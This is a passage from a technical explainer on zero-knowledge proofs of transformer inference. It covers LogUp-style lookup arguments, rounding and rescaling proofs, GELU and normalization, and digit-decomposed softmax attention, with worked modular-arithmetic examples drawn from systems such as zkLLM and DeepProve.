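If every entry in the list is in the table, the prover can make the two sides equal by setting each $m_j$, the multiplicity of row $j$, to the number of times the list uses that row. For example, the list $(4, 7, 7)$ gives $\frac{1}{X+4} + \frac{2}{X+7}$, so the rows containing 4 and 7 have multiplicities 1 and 2. If the list contains an entry $s$ that is not in the table, the left-hand side has a pole at $X = -s$, a point where a denominator becomes zero. The right-hand side has poles only at the negatives of table entries, so no choice of multiplicities makes the two sides equal.

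The fractions come from taking a logarithmic derivative, which is a polynomial's derivative divided by the polynomial itself. For the product of all $(X + S_i)$, this gives the sum on the left. Membership could also be written as an equation between products, with a factor $(X + T_j)^{m_j}$ for each row, but the hidden multiplicities would then be exponents, which take a lot of computation to prove. The logarithmic derivative turns them into ordinary coefficients.

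Plookup, the usual method from 2020 onward, also avoided exponents, but by having the prover merge the table and the hidden entries into one sorted list and commit to all of it. With LogUp, the prover instead commits to one multiplicity per table row. By Haböck's operation counts, this makes LogUp about 1.5 times as fast for a single list, and 3.9 to 4.5 times as fast when 20 lists share one table. Transformer layers can share a table in this way because they all apply the same activation function.

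### The steps of tlookup

Sun and colleagues turned the identity into tlookup, the lookup argument in zkLLM. It works as follows:

1. Both parties have the table $T$. The commitment to it does not need to hide anything.
2. The prover commits to the list $S$, counts how often it uses each row, and commits to the multiplicities $m$. This commitment does have to hide its contents, because the counts are a histogram of the model's activations.
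3. The verifier sends a random field element $\beta$, which takes the place of $X$.
4. The prover computes the inverses $A_i = 1/(\beta + S_i)$ and $B_j = 1/(\beta + T_j)$ and commits to both lists.
5. The parties run one sumcheck, which covers the three claims below.
6. The prover opens its commitments at the random points that the sumcheck produced.

The table is part of the model's public definition, and a wrong table would lead to valid proofs of the wrong function. In the *zkLLMPoT* protocol (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how well a committed model scores on an auditor's texts, the auditor therefore recomputes every table.

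The first claim in the sumcheck is that the two sums agree, $\sum_i A_i = \sum_j m_j B_j$. The others are that the inverses are correct, so $A_i(\beta + S_i) = 1$ for every $i$ and $B_j(\beta + T_j) = 1$ for every $j$. The last two are really long lists of equations. To compress each list into one, the verifier picks a random point $u$ and uses the weights $e(u, i)$ of the multilinear extension, which add up to 1. If all the inverses are right, then

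$$\sum_i e(u,i)\, A_i\, (\beta + S_i) = 1.$$

If even one is wrong, this equation holds only with negligible probability. The verifier then picks another random number $\rho$, weights the three claims by 1, $\rho$ and $\rho^2$, and adds them, which leaves one sum to check. Each term is a product of at most three multilinear polynomials, so the prover sends four numbers per round.

The prover can compute millions of inverses efficiently with a standard trick, which inverts the product of all the numbers once and recovers each inverse from it with about three multiplications. The prover's total work is proportional to $D$ if the table is no longer than the list. Every entry goes through the same steps independently of the others, which suits graphics processors. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for designing a new protocol, since most earlier lookup arguments process the list in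 sequence.

### Joining input and output

So far, the table contains single numbers, but an activation function needs input-output pairs. If the prover looked up the input and output in separate tables, it could combine a valid input with the output from a different row.

The verifier picks a random $\alpha$, and both parties replace each pair $(x, y)$ by a single key, $x + \alpha y$. The prover has to commit to all inputs and outputs before it learns $\alpha$. It does not need a new commitment for the keys, because Pedersen commitments can be added and scaled like the numbers inside them. The verifier therefore computes the commitment to the keys from the commitments to the inputs and outputs.

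In this example, arithmetic is modulo 97, the ReLU table covers inputs from −4 to 3, and a layer has the inputs $(-2, 1, 3, 1)$. The prover commits to them and to the outputs $(0, 1, 3, 1)$, then the verifier picks $\alpha = 10$. The keys are $-2$, which is 95 modulo 97, then $1 + 10 = 11$, $3 + 30 = 33$, and 11 again. The prover commits to the multiplicities, then the verifier picks $\beta = 5$.

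| Input $x$ | Output $y$ | Key $x + 10y$ | Multiplicity | Inverse of $5 +$ key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 49 |
| −2 | 0 | 95 | 1 | 65 |
| −1 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 91 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 33 | 1 | 23 |

The inverses for the hidden list are 65, 91, 23 and 91, which add up to 270, or 76 modulo 97. The sum for the table is $1 \cdot 65 + 2 \cdot 91 + 1 \cdot 23$, which is also 270, so the two sides agree.

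Now suppose the prover claims that the ReLU of the first 1 is 0. The pair $(1, 0)$ has the key 1, which is not in the table. The inverse of $5 + 1$ is 81, so the list now has the inverses 65, 81, 23 and 91, which sum to 66. The three honest rows contribute 82, so the cheating prover needs another 81 to match that sum.

### Why the order of the messages matters

If the prover already knew $\beta$, it could easily make up the missing 81. The row for −4 has the inverse 1, so giving that row a multiplicity of 81 would make both sums 66, and the verifier would accept. In general, once $\beta$ is known, the prover has to satisfy one linear equation and can choose a multiplicity for every row of the table.

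A prover that has to commit to $m$ first could try a multiplicity of 81 for that row. The sums would then agree only if $81/(\beta + 93) = 1/(\beta + 1)$, which holds only for $\beta = 5$. Multiplying out the denominators turns the identity into a polynomial equation of degree at most $D + N - 1$, so for any false list and any fixed $m$, at most 11 of the 97 values of $\beta$ make the sums agree. For a layer with $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) activations and a field of $2^{254}$ elements, the probability that a false list passes is below $2^{-229}$.

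The same reasoning applies to $\alpha$. A prover that knew in advance that $\alpha = 10$ could claim that the ReLU of 1 is 48. The key of this false pair would be $1 + 10 \cdot 48 = 481$, which is 93 modulo 97, the same as the key of the row for −4. A false pair can collide with a given row for at most one value of $\alpha$. In the example, the pair $(1, 0)$ collides with a row only when $\alpha$ is 0, 48 or 64. The safe order is therefore inputs and outputs first, then $\alpha$, then multiplicities, then $\beta$, then inverses.

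### A limit on the number of lookups

The identity also requires the number of lookups to be less than the characteristic of the field, which is the smallest number of 1s that add up to zero. The integers modulo $p$ have characteristic $p$, and so does any extension field of them.

A cheating prover could put the false key 1 into its list 97 times. Those copies contribute $97/(X + 1)$, which is zero modulo 97, so the pole disappears and the remaining fractions balance as if the false entries were not there.

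In a field of $2^{254}$ elements, such as the one in zkLLM, no computation approaches this limit on the number of lookups. The limit matters for small primes. A model with 128 layers of 16.8 million activations each makes $2^{31}$ lookups, one more than the popular prime $2^{31} - 1$. Drawing the challenges from an extension field doesn't raise the limit, because the characteristic stays the same. To stay below the limit, the designer can divide the lookups among several arguments, each with its own multiplicities.

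*Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp* (Eagen and Haböck, 2024) gives a way to keep a single argument. The verifier picks a random $\tau$, and the $i$-th fraction gets the numerator $\tau^i$ instead of 1. The copies of a false entry then contribute a sum of different powers of $\tau$, which is a nonzero polynomial in $\tau$. For $n$ lookups in total, it vanishes at a random point with probability below $n/|\mathbb{F}|$. One power per list is enough if each list is shorter than $p$. The method also works in fields of characteristic 2, where two copies of a false entry would otherwise cancel. The drawback is that the multiplicities become sums of random powers instead of small counts, and many commitment schemes can commit to small numbers with less computation.

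### Rescaling and ReLU together

After a matrix product, a layer has to divide by the scale, $\gamma$, and round before it applies ReLU. A single table for all three steps would need a row for every possible product, which is $B\gamma$ rows if there are $B$ possible values after rounding. With $\gamma = 65{,}536$ and rounded values that represent numbers from −8 to 8, $B$ is $2^{20}$ and the table would have about 69 billion rows.

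Sun and colleagues split each product $Z$ into a quotient and a remainder:

$$Z = \gamma Z' + R, \qquad -\frac{\gamma}{2} \le R \le \frac{\gamma}{2} - 1.$$

The prover looks up $Z'$ together with its ReLU in a table of $B$ rows, and $R$ in a table of $\gamma$ rows. The equation is arithmetic, so the prover proves it with sumcheck. The two tables have $B + \gamma$ rows in total, which is 1,114,112 in this example.

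The remainder lookup forces the prover to round correctly. The product of 0.73 and 1.25 from the first section is 3,919,134,720, which splits into the quotient 59,801 and the remainder 16,384. The quotient 0 with the remainder 3,919,134,720 also satisfies the equation, as does any other quotient with a suitable remainder. But only one of these remainders is in the table, because the table holds $\gamma$ consecutive numbers. The field must also be larger than $B\gamma$ so that nothing wraps around.

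If a product contains the scale factor more than twice, the remainder is too large for one table, so the prover splits it into digits and looks up each digit separately. In zkLLM, these tables have $2^{16}$ rows, and the number of lookups grows with the number of rescalings an activation requires.

With tlookup, a ReLU with one rescaling requires five committed numbers: the quotient, the remainder, the output, and an inverse for each of the two lookups. The bitwise proof in the previous section needed 32 committed bits for the same operation. These counts make the lookup look better than it is, because committing to a bit takes very little work, while committing to an inverse, which is effectively a random 254-bit number, takes much more. In the benchmarks that Haböck uses, committing to one full-size number on an elliptic curve takes the same time as 351 to 557 field multiplications. Eliminating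 the inverses is therefore the obvious way to reduce the work.

### LogUp-GKR: proving the sum without committing to inverses

Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, eliminate them by never dividing. They keep each fraction as a pair of numerator and denominator and add fractions by the school rule:

$$\frac{a_0}{b_0} + \frac{a_1}{b_1} = \frac{a_0 b_1 + a_1 b_0}{b_0 b_1}.$$

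The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one fraction is left, using only additions and multiplications. In the ReLU example, the fractions for the hidden list are $\frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{16}, \frac{1}{38}, \frac{1}{16}$. Modulo 97, the first two add up to $\frac{19}{48}$ and the last two to $\frac{54}{26}$, for a total of $\frac{79}{84}$. The eight table rows, with the multiplicities as numerators, add up to $\frac{46}{44}$. The verifier cross-multiplies to compare the totals: $79 \cdot 44$ and $46 \cdot 84$ are both 81 modulo 97. It also checks that neither denominator is zero, because the comparison would then be invalid. Papini and Haböck put both sides into one tree and negate the fractions on one side, so the verifier only has to check that the final numerator is zero and the final denominator is not.

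The tree is a layered arithmetic computation, so the GKR protocol can prove it level by level, starting from the total. At the bottom, only claims about $S$, $T$ and $m$ remain. The prover doesn't need to commit to the inverses or to anything inside the tree, so the lookup adds only a commitment to the multiplicities.

By Papini and Haböck's count, this takes 43 multiplications and 29 additions per looked-up number. The version with committed inverses takes 19 multiplications and 16 additions, but it also needs a commitment for every inverse, and each one takes several hundred more multiplications on an elliptic curve. From operation counts, they predicted that the prover would become at least ten times as fast with elliptic-curve commitments and two to ten times as fast with hash-based commitments, which require less computation.

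Using a tree makes the exchange between prover and verifier longer. For a tree with $2^{24}$ leaves, the sumchecks on its levels have 276 rounds in total, while the version with committed inverses needs about 24. Haböck had earlier described an intermediate option, in which the prover commits to one sum for each group of fractions. This reduces the number of commitments but raises the degree of the polynomials in the sumcheck. He estimated that groups of about 11 would be best for 20 lists.

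*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the tree. The system combines sumcheck with lookup arguments for all the operations in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. According to its software documentation, it uses LogUp-GKR for the lookups.

### Digits and interactive proofs

Another group of systems reduces commitment overhead by using a different kind of commitment, based on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a procedure that gives the prover and the verifier correlated random numbers. For each hidden value $x$, the prover holds a tag $M$ and the verifier holds a key $K = M + \Delta x$, where $\Delta$ is a secret that the verifier uses for all values. To change $x$ afterward, the prover would have to guess $\Delta$.

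Such a commitment takes only a few field operations and no elliptic curves, but the prover has to send data for every hidden value. Only someone who has $\Delta$ can check the proof, so these protocols cannot use the Fiat–Shamir transform. When Qu and colleagues ran a VOLE-based system on GPT-2, the two parties exchanged 2.24 GB for one proof.

That system comes from *An Efficient and Extensible Zero-knowledge Proof Framework for Neural Networks* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It reduces every non-linear function to statements that a number lies in a certain range or that one number is the exponential of another. For range statements, the prover can again use digits. With a 32-bit range, four lookups in a table of 256 rows replace one lookup in a table of 4.3 billion rows. Lu and colleagues report proofs of individual non-linear layers that are 169 to 477 times as fast as Mystique's.

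Digits can also be used without VOLE, and newer work combines them with proofs that anyone can check. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives short non-interactive proofs for common non-linear functions and reports that they are competitive in efficiency with the interactive protocols.

### GELU and SwiGLU

The ReLU proof above also works for GELU, with a different output column. The difficulty is that the table has to cover the largest activation that could occur, because even an honest prover cannot complete the proof if an activation falls outside the table. At a scale of 65,536, inputs from −128 to 128 already require $2^{24}$ rows, as many as there are activations in the example layer.

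For ReLU, digits get around this, because the function depends only on the sign and the number itself. GELU has no such simple structure, so Sun and colleagues rewrite it using the sigmoid function, $\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) \approx z \cdot \mathrm{Sigmoid}(1.702\,z).$$

The approximation is off by at most about 0.02. Softmax applied to the pair $(z, 0)$ gives $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(z)$ and $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(-z)$, so the prover can reuse its softmax proof for the sigmoid. That proof splits the exponential into digits and uses small tables. The prover must also prove a multiplication by $z$ and a rescaling.

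The same methods also prove SwiGLU. It multiplies the SiLU of $z$, which is $z \cdot \mathrm{Sigmoid}(z)$, by a second number $z'$, so the prover proves one sigmoid, two multiplications and the rescaling after them. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 both use SwiGLU, so a proof system limited to ReLU and GELU would leave out many of today's models.

Qu and colleagues avoid exponentials in GELU altogether. They start from ReLU, written as $(g + |g|)/2$, and subtract a correction:

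$$|g|\,\bigl(a|g|^2 + b|g| + c\bigr),$$

with fixed constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. A comparison of $|g|$ with a threshold switches the correction on or off. ReLU and GELU are nearly identical for large positive and negative inputs, so the polynomial only has to fit the region near zero. Unusually large inputs therefore cause no trouble, as they would with a polynomial alone. The prover has to supply the absolute value and the result of the comparison, and lookups show that both are correct.

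Both methods change the function slightly, which a full table would not. The proof then covers the modified function, so a provider has to serve that version for the proof to match what customers receive.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalization needs only one inverse square root for each row of numbers, although combining a square root with a division makes it look like the hardest of these operations. For a text of 1,024 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token, each normalization needs 1,024 inverse square roots.

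The proof starts with the mean and the variance, or for RMSNorm just the average of the squares. Apart from rounding, these need only arithmetic. The variance is a large number because squaring the scaled values also squares their scale factor, so Sun and colleagues use two lookups in a row. The first proves that the prover scaled the variance down correctly, using the quotient and remainder method above. The second finds the scaled-down value in a table of inverse square roots. The prover then multiplies every number in the row by the result, which is again arithmetic.

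However, each of those 4.2 million products has to be rescaled, so rounding takes far more lookups than the square roots do.

Qu and colleagues do without a table of square roots. The prover supplies the answer, and the proof shows that it is correctly rounded. For the square root of an integer $q_x$, the rounded answer $q_y$ must satisfy

$$(2q_y - 1)^2 \le 4q_x \le (2q_y + 1)^2 - 1.$$

With $q_x = 20$, the answer 4 passes, since $49 \le 80 \le 80$. The answer 5 fails, because 81 is greater than 80. Division works in the same way. To show that $q_z$ is $q_x / q_y$ rounded to the nearest integer, for positive $q_y$, the prover shows that

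$$q_y(2q_z - 1) \le 2q_x < q_y(2q_z + 1).$$

For 7 divided by 3, the answer 2 gives $9 \le 14 < 15$.

Each of these is a range statement. To prove that a number lies between two bounds, the prover subtracts the lower bound from the number and the number from the upper bound, then shows that both results are in a table of non-negative integers. These tables can need more than $2^{32}$ rows, so Qu and colleagues use Lasso, a lookup argument that breaks a large, regular table into small ones. For $m$ lookups in a table of $n$ rows, split into $c$ parts, the prover commits to about $3cm + cn^{1/c}$ numbers. With $n = 2^{32}$ and $c = 4$, this is 12 numbers per lookup, plus 1,024 for the tables.

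### Constraint fusion

If rounding causes most of the lookups, the best way to reduce them is to round less often. Qu and colleagues do this with a method they call constraint fusion. When one rounded result goes directly into another calculation that is also rounded, the prover skips the first rounding and proves both calculations together.

The standard deviation in LayerNorm shows how this works. Step by step, the model computes the mean and rounds it, computes the variance and rounds it, then takes the square root and rounds again, which makes three range statements. But the mean and the variance are fractions with known denominators. For a row $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with the sum $s$, they can be substituted into the last step, and multiplying out the denominators gives a single statement about the standard deviation $q_\sigma$:

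$$n^3(2q_\sigma - 1)^2 \le 4\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i - s)^2 < n^3(2q_\sigma + 1)^2.$$

The row $(7, 3, 3, 3, 4)$ has mean 4 and variance 2.4, so its standard deviation is about 1.55, which rounds to 2. The fused statement accepts 2, since $1{,}125 \le 1{,}200 < 3{,}125$. The step-by-step method first rounds the variance to 2, then rounds its square root, about 1.41, to 1. Qu and colleagues prove that a fused result is never further from the unrounded value of the combined formula than the step-by-step result. But the two methods can give different integers, so the model's public definition must specify which roundings it uses.

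For a text of $s$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, fusion reduces the roundings in a normalization from $3s + 2sd$ to $s + sd$. With 1,024 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the count drops from 8.4 million to 4.2 million. Fusion also halves the number of roundings in GELU.

Fusing more steps can add more work than it saves. The fused inequality contains the factor $n^3$, so its bounds are much further apart and the range check needs more digits. This hardly matters for one standard deviation per row. Also merging the standard deviation into the final division would save only 1,024 of the 4.2 million remaining roundings, but the prover would have to handle the larger expressions for every number in the row. Qu and colleagues leave that step separate.

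In measurements on GPT-2, fusion cut lookup time from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds and total proving time from 33.2 to 21.8 seconds. Lookups still took more than half of the total. The method also does not extend to exponentials. The rounding before an exponential has to stay because a table lookup needs an integer input. Merging an exponential with the step after it would require a different table for each layer, instead of one table for the whole model.

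## How is softmax attention proved?

A lookup table works for GELU because each output depends on a single input. In softmax, each output depends on a row of attention scores, so a table would need an entry for every possible combination of scores. For a text of only 32 tokens with 16-bit scores, Qu and colleagues calculate $2^{16 \times 32} = 2^{512}$ combinations, or about $10^{154}$.

Proof systems avoid this table by using a property called shift invariance. If the model subtracts the same constant $c$ from every score in a row, the softmax of the row does not change:

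$$\frac{e^{z_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

because the factor $e^{-c}$ cancels. With a suitable constant, softmax reduces to exponentials of single numbers, which tables can handle, and a condition on each row. Systems differ mainly in the constant they subtract and in what they prove about it.

### A constant that removes the division

zkAttn, the attention protocol in zkLLM, uses the constant that makes the shifted exponentials add up to 1. The denominator is then 1, and the softmax of $z_i$ is simply $e^{z_i - c}$. For quantized scores with scale $\gamma$ in a head of width $d_h$, let $\sigma = \gamma\sqrt{d_h}$, which also takes care of the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The constant is

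$$c = \sigma \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/\sigma},$$

rounded to an integer. Sun and colleagues prove attention in these steps:

1. The prover computes the scores $Z = QK^\top$ and proves this matrix product with sumcheck.
2. For each row, it computes $c$, commits to it and subtracts it from every score.
3. It writes each shifted score, with the sign reversed, as a short list of digits.
4. It looks up each digit in that digit's own table of exponentials.
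5. It multiplies the looked-up values, which gives the attention weights $Y$.
6. It adds up each row of $Y$ and shows that the sum is within a tolerance of its target.
7. It proves the product $YV$ with another sumcheck.

The prover does not prove that it computed the logarithm in step 2 correctly. Proving this would be very awkward in a finite field, and the row sums in step 6 make it unnecessary.

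### Splitting the exponential into digits

The table for a single exponential would still be far too large. In zkLLM, $Q$ and $K$ are each products of two numbers with scale $2^{16}$, and the prover multiplies them without rescaling first, so the scores have a scale of $2^{64}$. With another 16 bits for the integer part, the table would need $2^{80}$ rows.

Digits help because an exponential turns a sum into a product. Let $x = c - z_i$ be the shifted score with its sign reversed. Choose bases $b_0, \dots, b_{K-1}$, and let $B_k$ be the product of all bases before $b_k$, so $B_0 = 1$. Then

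$$x = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} B_k x_k \quad\text{with } 0 \le x_k < b_k, \qquad e^{-x/\sigma} = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{-B_k x_k/\sigma}.$$

Suppose $\sigma = 16$ and the shifted score is $-37$. In base 8, 37 has the digits 5 and 4, because $37 = 5 + 4 \cdot 8$. So

$$e^{-37/16} = e^{-5/16} \cdot e^{-32/16} = 0.7316 \cdot 0.1353 = 0.0990.$$

Each digit has eight possible values, and two tables with 8 entries replace one with 64.

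The tables have to contain integers, so the designer gives each one a scale $\theta_k$ and rounds:

$$T_k[x_k] = \mathrm{round}\bigl(\theta_k\, e^{-B_k x_k/\sigma}\bigr).$$

The scales multiply to $\theta$, the scale of the final weights, so the product of the looked-up values needs no rescaling. With $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 64$ and $\theta = 4{,}096$, the tables for the example are:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
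|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_0$ (steps of 1) | 64 | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 44 | 41 |
| $T_1$ (steps of 8) | 64 | 39 | 24 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The score $-37$ gets the weight $47 \cdot 9 = 423$, which represents 0.1033. The error comes from rounding such small table entries, and real systems use much larger scales.

For every score, the prover shows that the digits combine to $x$, that each digit and its exponential form a row of the right table, and that the exponentials multiply to the weight. The lookups also keep the digits within their ranges. Otherwise a prover could write 37 as $-3 + 5 \cdot 8$. A score larger than $c$ has no valid digits, because $x$ would be negative, which the field represents as a very large number.

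### How the row sum fixes the constant

Take a row with the scores 46, 40 and 19, again with $\sigma = 16$. The exact constant is 56.03, which the prover rounds to 56. With the tables above, 56 and its two neighbors give these results:

| Constant | Shifted scores | Weights | Row sum (target 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −9, −15, −36 | 2,340, 1,599, 450 | 4,389 |
| 56 | −10, −16, −37 | 2,184, 1,536, 423 | 4,143 |
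| 57 | −11, −17, −38 | 2,067, 1,440, 396 | 3,903 |

If the verifier tolerates a deviation of 100, only 56 passes. In general, raising $c$ by 1 multiplies every exponential in the row by $e^{-1/\sigma}$. Apart from rounding, the sum therefore falls as $c$ rises and crosses the target only once.

The prover also cannot use different constants for different scores in the same row. It commits to one constant per row, and the proof covers the subtraction. If $Z'$ is the matrix of shifted scores, the verifier checks at a random point $(u, v)$ that

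$$\tilde Z'(u,v) = \tilde Z(u,v) - \tilde c(u).$$

The constant depends only on the row, so $v$ does not appear in the last term.

Even an honest prover needs the tolerance, because it rounds the constant and the table entries. In the example, the honest prover's row sum is 4,143 instead of 4,096. The prover and verifier agree on a public table of all permitted sums, from $\theta - E$ to $\theta + E$ for a tolerance $E$, and the prover looks up each row's sum in that table.

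This leaves a dishonest prover some freedom. At a scale of $2^{64}$, changing the constant by 1 has almost no effect on the sum, so a tolerance of 1% would allow more than $10^{17}$ different constants for each row. But a wrong constant multiplies all the weights in a row, and so their sum, by the same factor. Apart from rounding in the tables, the weights can therefore be off by at most about 1%, and their ratios stay the same. A range of slightly different outputs can still pass verification, which could matter when two candidates for the next token have almost the same score.

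### The highest and lowest digits

Some of the digits do not need a table of exponentials. Sun and colleagues use five 16-bit digits in their experiments. The lowest three add up to less than $2^{48}$, which is less than 1/65,536 at a scale of $2^{64}$. Their exponential is above 0.99998, so the protocol replaces it with 1. The prover must still prove that these digits are in range, because an oversized low digit could offset a false high one. The other two digits cover values up to 65,536 in steps of 1/65,536.

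A digit can also stand for steps so large that any nonzero value makes the exponential almost zero. In the base-8 example, a fourth digit would count steps of 512, and $e^{-512/16}$ is about $10^{-14}$, so the table for such a digit contains 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for everything else.

Both shortcuts also make the other tables more precise. The scales $\theta_k$ must multiply to $\theta$, and the simplified digits have a scale of 1, so the middle tables can use larger scales and round more finely. The designer could also use fewer middle digits, which reduces rounding error but requires larger tables.

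### Subtracting the maximum

Ordinary software usually computes softmax by subtracting the largest score in the row, so that no exponential exceeds 1 and overflows. Several proof systems do the same. *NANOZK* describes the following steps:

1. Find the largest score $m$ in a row of up to 256 scores and subtract it from each of them.
2. Look up the exponential of each difference in a table for inputs from −8 to 0. Anything below −8 counts as −8.
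3. Add up the exponentials to get a sum $S$.
4. Look up the reciprocal $1/S$.
5. Multiply every exponential by $1/S$.

For the row 46, 40, 19, the differences are 0, −6 and −27, and their exponentials at scale 16 are 1, 0.687 and 0.185. These sum to 1.872, whose reciprocal is 0.534, so the weights are 0.534, 0.367 and 0.099. For a row of $n$ scores, the sum of the exponentials lies between 1 and $n$, because the largest score contributes exactly 1 and no other score contributes more. This limited range keeps the table of reciprocals short. Both tables contain only 1,024 evenly spaced points, and the proof interpolates linearly between them, which takes one multiplication and one addition.

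*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* also subtracts the maximum, but its ZK-DeepSeek system replaces $e^x$ with a power of 2, using $e^x = 2^{x \log_2 e}$. It splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction, looks up the power of 2 for the fraction, and handles the whole number by shifting bits. For example, $-37/16$ times $\log_2 e$ is $-3.336$. The table gives $2^{-0.336} = 0.792$, and a shift by three bits divides this by 8, which gives 0.0990 again. This is also a digit decomposition, but the high digit needs no exponential table. Shifting rounds the result, and the prover has to account for that. ZK-DeepSeek then divides each exponential by the row's sum instead of looking up a reciprocal.

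Qu and colleagues postpone the division. They multiply the exponentials by $V$ first and divide afterward:

$$P_{ik} = \frac{\sum_j e_{ij} V_{jk}}{\sum_j e_{ij}},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the exponential for positions $i$ and $j$. The prover then has to prove one rounded division for each output number instead of one for each attention weight. For 32 tokens in GPT-2, this and one other merged rounding reduce the roundings in an attention layer from 43,584 to 30,912.

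### What the prover must show about the maximum

The prover has to show that no score in the row exceeds $m$ and that $m$ is one of the scores. The exponential table can enforce the first condition. If the table contains only inputs up to zero, a score above $m$ produces a positive input, which has no matching entry. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the table's range in this way. It is a proof system for models with public weights, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

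The second condition is needed because the table rounds. With exact numbers, softmax would give the same result whatever constant is subtracted, but with rounding, a wrong constant can change the weights. Suppose the table's output scale is 4,096 and a dishonest prover claims that the largest of 46, 40 and 19 is 174. The three exponentials are then about $e^{-8}$, $e^{-8.4}$ and $e^{-9.7}$, which the table rounds to 1, 1 and 0. After the division, the weights are one half, one half and zero, instead of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10. To prevent this, the proof can include a check that the product of all the differences $m - z_j$ is zero, which is only possible if $m$ equals one of the scores.

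In zkAttn, the same attempt would fail even without an extra check, because the weights would add up to nearly zero instead of 4,096. zkAttn does not divide by the sum, a step that would hide such an error.

| | zkAttn | Maximum and division |
|---|---|---|
| Row constant | Logarithm of the sum of exponentials | Largest score |
| What the prover shows about it | The resulting weights add up to 1, within a tolerance | It is at least as large as every score and equals one of them |
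| Exponential | One table per digit | One table, with interpolation or bit shifts in some systems |
| Work after the exponentials | One lookup per row for the sum | Division by the sum, or a reciprocal lookup and products, with rounding |
| Outputs the proof accepts | A narrow range | Exactly one, if the model's definition fixes every rounding |

Solberg designs Sable so that only one output can pass verification. Every step has a single valid result, from the roundings in softmax to the choice of the next token. Sable also has to keep its sums from wrapping around, because it works modulo a prime of about $2^{31}$. For a text of $2^{20}$ tokens, the denominator of a softmax can reach $2^{30}$, so Solberg has to prove bounds on all such numbers. zkLLM uses a much larger field, so its sums can grow far larger before they wrap around.

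### Later uses of the digit method

Newer systems still use the digit method. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a proof system for fine-tuning language models, splits the exponential's input into digits and uses one lookup table for each digit, as zkAttn does.

In the zkLLMPoT protocol of October 2026, Liang and colleagues use a mixed-radix version, in which each digit can have its own base. zkLLM's general formula already allows this. The prover again only shows that the lowest digits are in range, and the highest digit saturates, so very negative scores all get the same result. The prover uses sumcheck to prove the product of the remaining digits' exponentials. This product has degree 4, the highest in the protocol, so the prover sends five numbers per round. The prover keeps each row's constant hidden and shows that it lies within a permitted range.

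This is good evidence that the method remained useful for more than two years, but not that it is the best available. zkLLMPoT reuses part of zkLLM's software for graphics processors, so keeping the same approach to softmax was natural. Softmax also still took the largest share of its proving time, 56% to 64% for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens.

### Causal masking

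A causal mask removes the scores for later positions, so position $i$ uses only the scores for positions $j \le i$. The proof has to cover the mask, because a prover that ignored it would be running a different model.

One way to handle masked scores is to leave them out. Qu and colleagues compute and sum exponentials only for $j \le i$. The rows then have different lengths, but sumcheck works best on full rectangular tables.

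Another way is to give the masked positions a very low score, so that their weights become zero. ZK-DeepSeek fills the unused places in a row with a large negative constant for the same purpose. In the digit method, such a score has a nonzero highest digit, for which the table returns 0. The table must return exactly 0 for these scores. If it treats everything below −8 as −8, each masked position keeps an exponential of about 0.0003, and a thousand of them together count for a third as much as the highest-scoring position.

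The prover can also multiply the exponentials by a public matrix $M$ that contains 1 where $j \le i$ and 0 elsewhere. For 1,024 tokens, this matrix has about a million entries, but the verifier doesn't have to go through them. It needs the multilinear extension of $M$ at just one random point, and can compute this one binary digit at a time. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the variables for the highest digits of $i$ and $j$, and let $M'$ be the same matrix for the remaining digits. Then

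$$\tilde M(u, v) = u_1(1 - v_1) + \bigl(u_1 v_1 + (1-u_1)(1-v_1)\bigr)\,\tilde M'(u', v').$$

If $i$ has the digit 1 and $j$ has 0, then $j$ is smaller and the entry is 1. If the digits are equal, the next pair is compared. If no digits are left, $i$ and $j$ are equal and the entry is 1. For 1,024 tokens, the comparison takes ten steps. Solberg divides the score matrix into tiles, and masked entries inside a tile count as 0.

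Masking also lets a prover prove a finished prompt and reply in a single forward pass. No position depends on later ones, so the pass gives the same values at each position as the model computed during generation. Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve works this way, proving the finished sequence instead of reproducing the generation step by step.

### Several heads in one proof

All heads perform the same operations, so the prover can stack their matrices and treat the head's number as another index. If $t$ is a random point for this index, the scores of all heads satisfy

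$$\tilde Z(t, u, v) = \sum_{h} \sum_{i} e(t, h)\, \tilde Q(h, u, i)\, \tilde K(h, v, i),$$

where $e(t,h)$ is the weight from the multilinear extension. With 32 heads, this adds five rounds to the sumcheck. Without stacking, the prover would need 32 separate proofs.

The lookups combine in the same way. zkLLMPoT puts all the heads of a layer into one softmax argument, so the heads share the digit tables. For a model with 32 heads and a text of 512 tokens, this argument covers $2^{23}$ scores, or about 8.4 million, and its longest sumcheck has 23 rounds.

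After softmax, the model joins the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Joining them needs no proof because it only changes how the numbers are indexed.

Some newer models, including Google's Gemma 3, save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. DeepProve supports this. In the proof, several heads lead to claims about the same key matrix, and the verifier can merge these claims as it does for any other matrix that several operations use.

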